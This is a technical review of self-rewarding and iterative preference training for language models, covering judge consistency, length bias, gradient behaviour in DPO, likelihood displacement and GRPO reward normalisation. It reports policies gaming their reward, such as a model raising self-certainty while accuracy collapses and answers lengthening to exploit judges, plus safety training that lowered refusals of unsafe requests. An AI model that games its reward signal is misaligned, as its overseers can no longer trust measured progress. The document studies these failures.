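In self-rewarding training, the same model writes the answers and grades them, so its grading errors are unlikely to be purely random. If the model has learned the false claim that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, it may repeat the claim in an answer and then mark that answer as correct. A sample that states the fact correctly could even score lower.

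The extreme case is a model rewarded only for its own confidence. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are, on average over the answer, from giving every token equal probability. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained this way on mathematics problems, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, the final model computed 284/2 = 142, left 142 out of its list of divisors, and then checked the list repeatedly without finding the omission. Its self-certainty for this answer was higher than the best checkpoint's for its own answer.

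Lu and colleagues also tried rewarding the two most confident answers in each group equally and giving the rest nothing. This version is closer to preference training because only the ranking counts. The model's accuracy peaked higher, at 75.9%, but still ended at 6.1%. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which the policy can raise its reward directly by becoming more confident. A loop with written grades and only a few rounds of DPO should be less fragile, but its design doesn't rule out the same kind of failure.

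In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested self-judging in a setting closer to ordinary iterative DPO. Their roughly 7-billion-parameter models graded poorly when prompted for a score, so the team ranked answers by implicit reward, measured against the initial model. They then compared how successive versions of a Llama 3 model ranked the same five answers.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of answer pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the models as judges, tau was −0.22 between the fine-tuned starting model and the model after one preference round, and −0.08 between that model and the next. The first two judges agreed on the order of only 39% of pairs, while random rankings would agree on 50%. They picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts, and the next two judges did so for 12%, compared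 with 5% expected by chance.

These figures limit how accurate the judges can be. When two judges order a pair differently, only one of them can be right. If they agree on 39% of pairs, their average accuracy across all the pairs can't exceed about 70%, even if they are right every time they agree.

CREAM addresses this by training on each pair in both orders. The judge's preferred order gets weight $C$ and the reverse order gets $1-C$, where $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the current and previous judges rank alike. The loss is then lowest at an implicit margin of $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ (in the paper's notation, which folds β into the reward). For $C = 0.73$ that margin is about 1, whereas the standard DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With this change, Kendall's tau rose to 0.46 and then 0.84.

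Average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering benchmarks also declined less with CREAM. With plain self-rewarding, it peaked at 81.0% after one preference round and fell to 68.6% after five. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.7% and ended at 82.7%. This suggests that overconfident labels caused some of the decline under plain self-rewarding. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. CREAM also uses one value of $C$ for a whole round, so it cannot single out the unreliable pairs.

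Changing only the judge is a more direct test. Wang, He and colleagues did this with Llama 2, a weaker model. When the model judged its own responses, average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two preference rounds. Accuracy rose to 59.4% with an external reward model as the judge. However, the external judge had an unusual advantage, because the team also gave it the correct answers from the benchmarks' training data.

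### Judges that reward length

A judge can also rank answers consistently but by the wrong quality. Language models and reward models tend to favor long answers. This bias makes little difference when one answer is much better than the other, but it can determine which one the judge prefers when they are close in quality.

Suppose the noisy judge from the label-accuracy calculation also gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.3, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. At a true gap of 2, the judge chooses the better answer 92% of the time and the longer answer 53% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, it chooses the better answer 55% of the time and the longer answer 58% of the time. The bias is the same in both cases, but the labels on the close pairs are a more reliable signal of length than of quality.

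This could help explain why answers grow so much in iterative training. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback's ready-made answers and then on its own answers to the same prompts, using the same reward model to rank both sets. Training on its own answers increased the average response length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.8 points, but the length-controlled rate by only 2.9. Further rounds made the length problem worse. Shen and colleagues argue that a model's own answers are too alike for a reward model to rank accurately, which fits the calculation, but they also blame the DPO loss.

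*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between raw and length-controlled results. The paper compares two kinds of fixed judge in SPPO and GPO, two iterative methods that train the policy on estimates of how strongly the judge prefers each answer to its alternatives. One judge is an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and the other is a general preference model, which compares answers along several learned dimensions. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after three rounds, with the ordinary reward model's result first in each cell.

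| Method and judge size | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

In every row, the general preference model led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. (The paper gives the lengths in tokens, but this benchmark normally counts characters.) Umer and colleagues link the growth in length to a bias towards long answers in GPT-4 Turbo, which graded the finished models. But GPT-4 Turbo did not pick the training data, so the pressure towards length must have come from inside the training loop. The judges also stayed fixed during training,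 so this kind of failure can happen without the judge drifting.

The paper's own method uses the same kind of preference model in reinforcement learning, but rescales each dimension separately so that none can dominate. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% with an average length of 1,600. Rescaling all dimensions together lowered the win rate to 52.3% and raised the average length to 2,104. A judge that detects several kinds of quality can therefore still push the policy towards longer responses if the training step lets one dimension outweigh the rest.

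Length bias, the judge's preference for longer answers, can also narrow the reward gap. Once the policy makes every answer long, the part of the gap that came from length disappears. Developers sometimes narrow the gap themselves to counter this bias. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the chosen answer is the shortest with a score near the top, and the rejected answer is the longest with a score near the bottom. In the last round, "near" meant within 40% of the range between the highest and lowest scores, so a pair's gap could be as small as 20% of that range.

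### What the outside judge saw

The ninefold narrowing looks like evidence against this view, because an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, measured it. If large differences had remained and only the self-judge had stopped detecting them, GPT-4o-mini should still have detected them.

That reasoning is incomplete because GPT-4o-mini scored only the pairs that the self-judge had selected. Lower agreement between the two judges could have produced the fall on its own.

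A smaller spread in true quality can itself lower the agreement between the judge's scores and true quality. In the calculation with seven noisy scores, the judge's error stays the same, but the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.20 as the true spread falls from 1 to 0.2. When the spread falls 3.5-fold, from 1 to 0.29, the true gap shrinks ninefold because the correlation falls too. So lost variety need not account for the whole fall in the gap, even though the paired answers grew more alike.

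Wang, Wang and colleagues also repeated the plain self-rewarding loop with a separate, fixed judge, AutoJ-13B. After four rounds, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.9%, compared with 19.7% with the self-judge, and the Arena-Hard score was 13.8, compared with 8.8. But the length-controlled win rate was 19.6%, compared with 19.9% with the self-judge, although AutoJ-13B had led by 3.9 points a round earlier. With a smaller version, AutoJ-6B, the length-controlled win rate was 21.0%. If the self-judge had been the main obstacle in this run, replacing it should have produced a larger and more lasting gain in the length-controlled win rate.

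## What near-identical pairs do to the training update

The standard DPO loss ignores the size of the reward gap, so a small gap can affect the update only if the two answers are very alike or the label is wrong. A small gap doesn't guarantee either. For example, two quite different poems can both deserve a 4. Similar answers can also have a large gap, as when two solutions differ in one digit but deserve a 5 and a 1.

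Researchers disagree about what very similar answers do to the update. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that it vanishes, while Shen and colleagues argue that it becomes too large. A third possibility is that each pair produces an update of normal size, but wrong labels make the updates cancel out.

### The claim that the gradient vanishes

Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. Theorem 1 of Wang, Wang and colleagues bounds the size of the direction term in the DPO gradient:

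$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rVert\;\le\;C_{h_w,h_l}\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert.$$

The proof follows the gradient along a straight line from one representation to the other. $C$ is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes anywhere on that line, so the total change can't exceed $C$ times the line's length. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that as the representations converge, the direction term goes to zero and learning stagnates.

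In a simple enough model, near-identical answers produce a small update. Cai and colleagues give each answer a fixed list of features, and in their linear model the update is proportional to the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' lists.

The argument is weaker for a real language model because $C$ depends on the pair. The proof shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but gives no single value that covers every pair and every round. If $C$ doubled each time the distance halved, the bound would never fall, so it would not force the gradient to shrink.

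The proof also assumes a one-to-one map between answers and the points of a continuous space. Answers are strings of tokens, with no continuous path from "142" to "143". The proof then converts probabilities with a formula for continuous variables, which contains an extra factor. That factor drops out of the gradient only if the map stays fixed during training, but here the network computes the representations, so the map changes with the parameters.

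Two almost identical answers can still produce a large update. Suppose they differ only in their last token, and training changes only the network's final layer. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the gradients of a shared opening cancel exactly. The whole update therefore comes from the last position, where the network predicts both tokens from the same hidden state $h$, the vector that summarises the text so far. The update adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's weights and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's. The direction term has length $\sqrt2\,\lVert h\rVert$, however long the shared text is.

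The similarity of the gradients matters more than the similarity of the representations. If the two answers' gradients both have length $G$ and the angle between them has cosine $c$, the direction term has length $G\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. This is 1.41$G$ for unrelated gradients, 0.45$G$ at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14$G$ at 0.99. Similar answers can therefore shrink the update, but a tenfold reduction requires almost parallel gradients. *ConfPO* (2025) also reports that gradient sizes across the tokens of Llama 3 8B's answers follow a long-tailed distribution, so a single differing token might account for a large share of the gradient or hardly any.

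Even a real tenfold reduction in gradient size might not slow training much. Developers usually train with Adam or a close variant, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps would stay about the same size if every pair's gradient shrank tenfold. Smaller gradients do harm mainly when they shrink relative to the noise, or when some pairs lose influence to others.

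### The claim that the gradient is too large

Shen and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's ready-made answers with answers that Mistral-7B wrote itself. The average similarity between chosen and rejected answers, according to a separate text-embedding model, was 0.64 for the ready-made pairs and 0.86 for the self-generated ones. The model also found its own answers much more probable:

| Source of the pairs | Similarity | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected |
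|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −1.14 | −1.93 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

They argue that forcing a model to separate two very similar, highly probable answers can produce an "overestimated gradient value", and they suspect this leads to long, uninformative answers.

Taken literally, the claim doesn't follow from the log-probabilities, because tokens that the model already expects tend to produce smaller gradients. When a token has probability $p$, its gradient with respect to the network's output scores has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. A log-probability of −0.27 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of 76%, which gives a length of about 0.24 to 0.34. The typical token probability for UltraFeedback's rejected answers is 15%, which gives about 0.85 to 1.2.

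The claim makes more sense if "overestimated" means larger than the pair's trivial difference in quality justifies. On this reading, the two papers don't contradict each other, because the gradient could be smaller than for an ordinary pair and still be too large.

To fix the problem, Shen and colleagues change the weight. Write $s_\theta$ for the policy's plain log-probability gap between chosen and rejected, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's. Their α-DPO loss is

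$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

At the start of a round the two gaps are equal, so the weight is $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\text{ref}})$ instead of one half. With β = 0.1 and an illustrative α of 0.5, a pair gets a weight of 0.73 if the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 20 units higher than for the rejected one, and 0.27 if it is 20 units lower. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the reference model ranks the two answers in the same order as the judge. The full method, AIPO, adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, because α-DPO alone lowered the probability of both answers.

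This remedy barely changes the weight of the pairs that motivated it. Two nearly identical answers usually have nearly equal log-probabilities, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ is close to zero and the weight stays close to one half. The new weight does discourage length, because long answers tend to have low log-probabilities and a short chosen answer gets more weight. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with answers averaging 1,977 characters, while SPPO reached 38.8% with 2,066. With Mistral-7B, AIPO led by only 1.1 points and its answers were longer than SPPO's. These results support the recipe, but they don't show that similar pairs had produced excessive gradients.

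### Updates that cancel out

Wrong labels can weaken training even if every pair's gradient has its normal size. Let $g$ be the direction term when the better answer is marked as chosen. If the label is wrong, the direction term is $-g$. At the start of a round the weight is one half either way, so with label accuracy $p$ the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\,p\,g-(1-p)\,g\,\big]=\frac{\beta}{2}\,(2p-1)\,g.$$

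For the noisy judge described earlier, a true gap of 2 gave a label accuracy of 92%, which keeps 0.84 of the update that perfect labels would give. A gap of 1 gave 76%, which keeps 0.52. A gap of 0.2 gave 56%, which keeps 0.12, and an accuracy of 50% would keep none of the update.

Training averages the gradient over a batch of pairs, and Wang, Wang and colleagues used batches of 32. Suppose all 32 pairs reflect the same distinction, and that their average push on the policy would be 1 in the right direction if every label were correct. At 92% label accuracy, the average push is 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across batches. At 56%, the average is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so about a quarter of batches push the policy the wrong way. A batch with 56% accuracy would need about 160 times as many pairs to be as reliable as one with 92% accuracy. Adam doesn't fix this,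 because it rescales signal and noise together.

The margin that training should produce also gets smaller. As in CREAM, but with $p$ in place of $C$, the average update reaches zero at an implicit margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.4 when $p$ is 92% and 0.24 when it is 56%. A policy that generalises across many pairs would stop at that margin, while one that memorises individual pairs would go on to fit the wrong labels too.

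All of this assumes random errors, because systematic errors don't cancel. The length-biased judge described earlier picked the better answer in 55% of close pairs and the longer one in 58%, which gives an average push of 0.10 towards quality and 0.16 towards length. Answers could therefore get longer, as Shen and colleagues observed, without any excess in the gradient.

### Gradient entanglement

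Even when the labels are right, training on similar pairs can also widen the margin while lowering the probability of the chosen answer. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call gradient entanglement.

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by about

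$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx K\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx K\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

where $K$ is the step size times β times the pair's weight, and $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient. The margin itself grows by $K\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

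Suppose $g_w$ has length 10 and $g_l$ has length 12. If their cosine is 0.5, the inner product is 60, so the chosen answer gains $40K$ and the rejected one loses $84K$. If their cosine is 0.9, the inner product is 108, so the chosen answer loses $8K$ and the rejected one loses $36K$. Swapping the lengths at this cosine would make both answers gain. When the gradients are nearly parallel, a small difference in their lengths determines whether both answers gain or lose. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which pulls both answers down.

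Shared wording makes the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses more parallel. To show this, the team trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed in a single word. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", training made the right one more probable. When both answers continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment", training made the right one less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

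A shared ending has this effect because DPO pushes up the probability of its words after "Positive" and pushes down the probability of the same words after "Negative". If the policy gives those words a slightly lower probability after the rejected label, the downward push is stronger, and because the contexts are similar, it also pushes down their probability in the chosen answer. A shared opening has no such effect because its two gradients cancel.

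The formula fits the direction of these results better than their size. In the tests with shared endings, the measured gradients still met the condition for the chosen answer's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the approximation, which holds only for very small steps.

### Where the lost probability goes

When both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answer's probability in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

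The simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely.

Training on a near-identical pair can raise the score of a word with the opposite meaning. Suppose, for example, that the network represents each word with two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). A word's score is the dot product of its numbers and the hidden state. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, (0, −1). That step leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers "Never" by 1 and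 raises "Yes" by 0.5. "No" and "Never" express negation equally, so training on the pair does nothing to stop the model from losing it.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that training on one-word pairs always works as intended, but only for a model whose hidden states are frozen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues analyze a model whose hidden states change, as they do in full training.

For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states used to predict each token of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

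$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. The team trained three models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from low to high. The chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the inner product of the answers' last hidden states, did not predict displacement. The cosine similarity that Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked is closer to the inner product than to CHES, so the rise they found is weak evidence for displacement as well as for a vanishing gradient.

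In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues took two models that already refused most of these requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and refusals were preferred to compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

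This is strong evidence that training on similar pairs changes the policy. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so a bias in the reward model can't be the main cause. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more pairs the refusal rate dropped again.

The refusal experiment resembles a late round of iterative training, when a model that is already fairly good writes both answers. It is also a bad case, because the alternative to a refusal is so harmful. In ordinary instruction following, the lost probability may go to answers that are just as good, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues think it often does. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports milder displacement when both answers came from the current policy, in a toy model with four prompts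 and ten possible answers. It suggests that this happens because the policy's own rejected answers start out more probable and take longer to collapse. But the refusal experiment also used the models' own answers, so on-policy sampling does not guarantee mild displacement.

Several teams have tried to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling by changing the loss. The simplest method adds a term that directly raises that probability, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues did for mathematics. In the refusal experiment, the added term stopped the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that this term easily dominates the update. With β at 0.1 and the term at full strength, it pushes the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Their loss instead limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by making the rejected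 answer less likely. If the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability. *GAW-PO* (2026) weakens the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of chosen answers.

### Reward-based training

In reinforcement learning with a numerical reward, a small difference in scores can directly shrink the update. A policy-gradient method multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward minus the average reward for the prompt. If all the answers score the same, every multiplier is zero.

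Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on this effect. If $V(x)$ is the policy's average reward on a prompt and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum answer length and γ measures how sensitive the network's output scores are to its parameters. A ninefold fall in the spread would lower the bound by a factor of 4.3. The average reward doesn't appear, so the gradient can vanish while every answer is bad.

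This is also only an upper bound, but the team tested it. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had a spread near zero and a low average reward. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the initial spread correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed a prompt's average reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. To rule out poor sampling as the cause, the researchers also built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on the low-spread examples, while supervised fine-tuning quickly solved them.

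Adam didn't help, because it rescales the whole batch and leaves prompts with little reward spread a tiny share of the update. Raising the learning rate made results on NarrativeQA worse. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54, partly because it gave the model some better answers to reinforce.

Standard GRPO removes the link between reward spread and update size. It divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the main difference from variants that only subtract the average. With two answers per group, the resulting advantages depend only on which answer has the higher reward, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A gap of 0.1 then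 counts as much as a gap of 5, as in DPO.

The rescaling enlarges noise too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a group of eight answers in which seven get equal rewards and one scores a single step higher. After rescaling, the best answer has an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the step. One right answer and seven wrong ones would produce the same numbers. If the step is within the judge's error, chance determines which answer the update strongly reinforces. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum noise level for the rescaled gradient. This minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it.

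Removing the division helps when the rewards are noisy. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with a learned reward model reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with standard GRPO and 52.6% without the division. Its answers also became slightly more varied. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, because the differences in reward were real.

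## What happens when the gap is widened again

If a narrow reward gap slows training, widening it should restore progress, but the four explanations for the narrowing don't all predict this. If close pairs are the most useful, a wider gap should slow the policy's improvement. If the policy has converged, a wider gap should do little unless it comes with better answers or new problems. If the policy's answers have become too similar, a wider gap should help. It should also help if the judge can no longer tell answers apart, because even a poor judge can usually recognise a much worse answer.

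### Temporal Self-Rewarding

Wang, Wang and colleagues widened the gap from both ends. Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, has two phases in each round.

1. The current policy and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current policy grades all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. Once the policy has improved, the worst answer should often be an anchored negative, written by the initial model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
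2. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current policy grades them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO then trains the current policy on the new pairs.

Each round of this method needs two DPO runs, so the team compared two rounds of it with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.69% for plain self-rewarding. The gap measured by GPT-4o-mini was also better preserved, though over two rounds rather than four.

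The team then removed the future model and ran four rounds with only anchored negatives, reaching 29.06%. The table compares the versions after equal numbers of DPO runs, with length-controlled win rates in parentheses.

| DPO runs | Plain self-rewarding | Anchored negatives only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99% (13.29%) | 11.61% (14.35%) | – |
| 2 | 15.71% (17.00%) | 19.69% (20.96%) | 19.07% (20.48%) |
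| 3 | 17.08% (17.54%) | 27.20% (24.75%) | – |
| 4 | 19.69% (19.92%) | 29.06% (25.73%) | 29.44% (27.94%) |

Anchored negatives account for nearly all of the gain in the raw win rate. The future model added 0.4 points to the raw win rate and 2.2 points to the length-controlled win rate.

In the first round, the current policy and the initial model are the same, so anchoring only means taking the worst of fourteen samples instead of the worst of seven. That added 0.6 points, so the larger pool probably explains little of the later lead. The two runs entered the second round with almost equally good policies, which should have produced chosen answers of almost equal quality. The anchored run gained 8.1 points in that round, and the plain run gained 4.7. This is the paper's best evidence that worse rejected answers help, although each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.3 points.

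The lead grew most in the third round, when the anchored run gained 7.5 points and the plain run 1.4. By then the anchored run's chosen answers also came from a better policy. In the fourth round, the anchored run gained 1.9 points and the plain run 2.6, even though the plain run's gap was at its narrowest and anchoring should have helped most. Anchoring seems to have delayed the slowdown without preventing it, so convergence may be part of the explanation.

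The results also vary a lot between models. This table gives the final scores, with plain self-rewarding first in each cell.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.42% → 8.20% | 3.37% → 3.41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.69% → 29.44% | 19.92% → 27.94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.91% → 33.66% | 35.57% → 38.70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.14% → 35.90% | 21.53% → 34.01% |
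| Mistral 7B | 27.58% → 35.16% | 25.48% → 30.58% |

At 70B, the raw gain of 0.75 points is smaller than the sampling error. After two DPO runs, plain self-rewarding was ahead, at 28.2% to 23.1%, and it still gained 3.0 points in its fourth round, so a narrow gap may not have been limiting this model. The team tracked the outside gap on the 8B model, so it is unclear how far the gap narrowed at 70B.

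### What else the method changed

Temporal Self-Rewarding made the answers longer. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B model's answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 with plain self-rewarding. Length explains only a small part of the 8B model's lead, which is still 8.0 points after controlling for length. The 3B model's lead disappears under the same control.

Length also matters more when a fixed outside judge picks the pairs. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, Temporal Self-Rewarding led by 6.5 points in raw win rate but only 0.3 points with length control. With AutoJ-6B, the leads were 6.2 and 1.4 points.

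Anchored negatives could cause this growth directly. The initial model's answers averaged 1,324 characters on this benchmark, and one round of plain self-rewarding raised the average to 1,567. When new answers are paired with the initial model's, the chosen answer will therefore tend to be the longer one, and DPO will train the policy to write longer answers as well as better ones.

The methods used equal compute only in the number of DPO runs. For every 28 answers that plain self-rewarding samples in four rounds, the full method samples 42 in two rounds, and the version with anchored negatives alone samples 56.

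Label accuracy probably rose too. If the usual rejected answer is only 0.2 points worse than the chosen one and an anchored negative is 1.2 points worse, label accuracy for the noisy judge described earlier would rise from 56% to 80%. The success of anchoring is therefore consistent with both the collapse explanation and the judge explanation.

Two of the paper's baselines, SPIN and SPIN-Fair, isolate the effect of the rejected answer better. Both take their chosen answers from the same fixed dataset, but SPIN-Fair rejects the lowest-scoring of the policy's samples. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than SPIN's in all four rounds, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. But neither method improved the model much. SPIN finished at 8.9% and SPIN-Fair at 9.8%, against 8.7% before training, so the comparison could easily understate how much the rejected answer matters when training works well.

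### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the quality of the chosen answer matters far more than the quality of the rejected one. The team used a reward model to rank five existing answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one round on different pairings of chosen and rejected answers, and averaged three runs for each pairing.

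| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average reward gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8% |

Pairing the best answer with the second best gave a better model than pairing the second best with the worst, even though the reward gap was less than half as wide. Per point of reward, improving the chosen answer raised the win rate about five times as much as worsening the rejected one. The pattern was similar on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where win rates were 19.2% to 20.9% when the chosen answer was the best and 15.2% to 20.9% when the rejected answer was the worst.

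In a second experiment, the team kept the chosen answers identical and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. By contrast, improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

The paper's Theorem 4.3 helps to explain this. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

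$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities of drawing $y$ as a chosen or a rejected answer. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers (good, fair, bad and terrible), the reference gives each a probability of 25%, and β is 1. The chosen answers are good 60% of the time, fair 38%, and bad or terrible 1% each. The rejected answers are good 20% of the time, fair 30%, bad 40% and terrible 10%. Training then raises the good answer's probability to 68%. If the rejected answers become worse, with 10% bad and 40% terrible, the good answer still gets 68%. The chosen answers already contained almost nothing bad or terrible, so the policy had little left to learn from that difference. But if the rejected answers have exactly the same distribution as the chosen ones,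 the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy stays at 25%.

Theorem 4.5 covers a loop in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are ordinary samples from the current policy. Cai and colleagues write the gradient at the start of a round as

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(F^{+}-F^{-}\big),$$

where $F^{+}$ and $F^{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected answers. For ordinary samples from the policy, $F^{-}$ is zero on average, because the policy's probabilities must always add up to one. What remains is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and it doesn't weaken just because the rejected answers improve. In the experiments, this kind of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback and plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

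Self-rewarding training lacks this protection because its chosen answers also come from the policy. If the judge picked both answers at random, $F^{+}$ would also be zero on average and the policy would learn nothing. Anchored negatives make $F^{-}$ an average over the initial model's answers, so training pushes the policy away from whatever that model tended to write, including its shorter answers.

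### How both results can be right

The two papers tested different ranges. The smallest average gap in the experiments on chosen quality was about 1.0, where the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 across prompts. A ninefold narrowing could bring a loop's gap closer to zero than any gap in these experiments, and the theory predicts a weak signal there. Once the gap is wide enough, making the rejected answer even worse should add little. Xiao and colleagues found much the same pattern when they varied the rejected answer's position.

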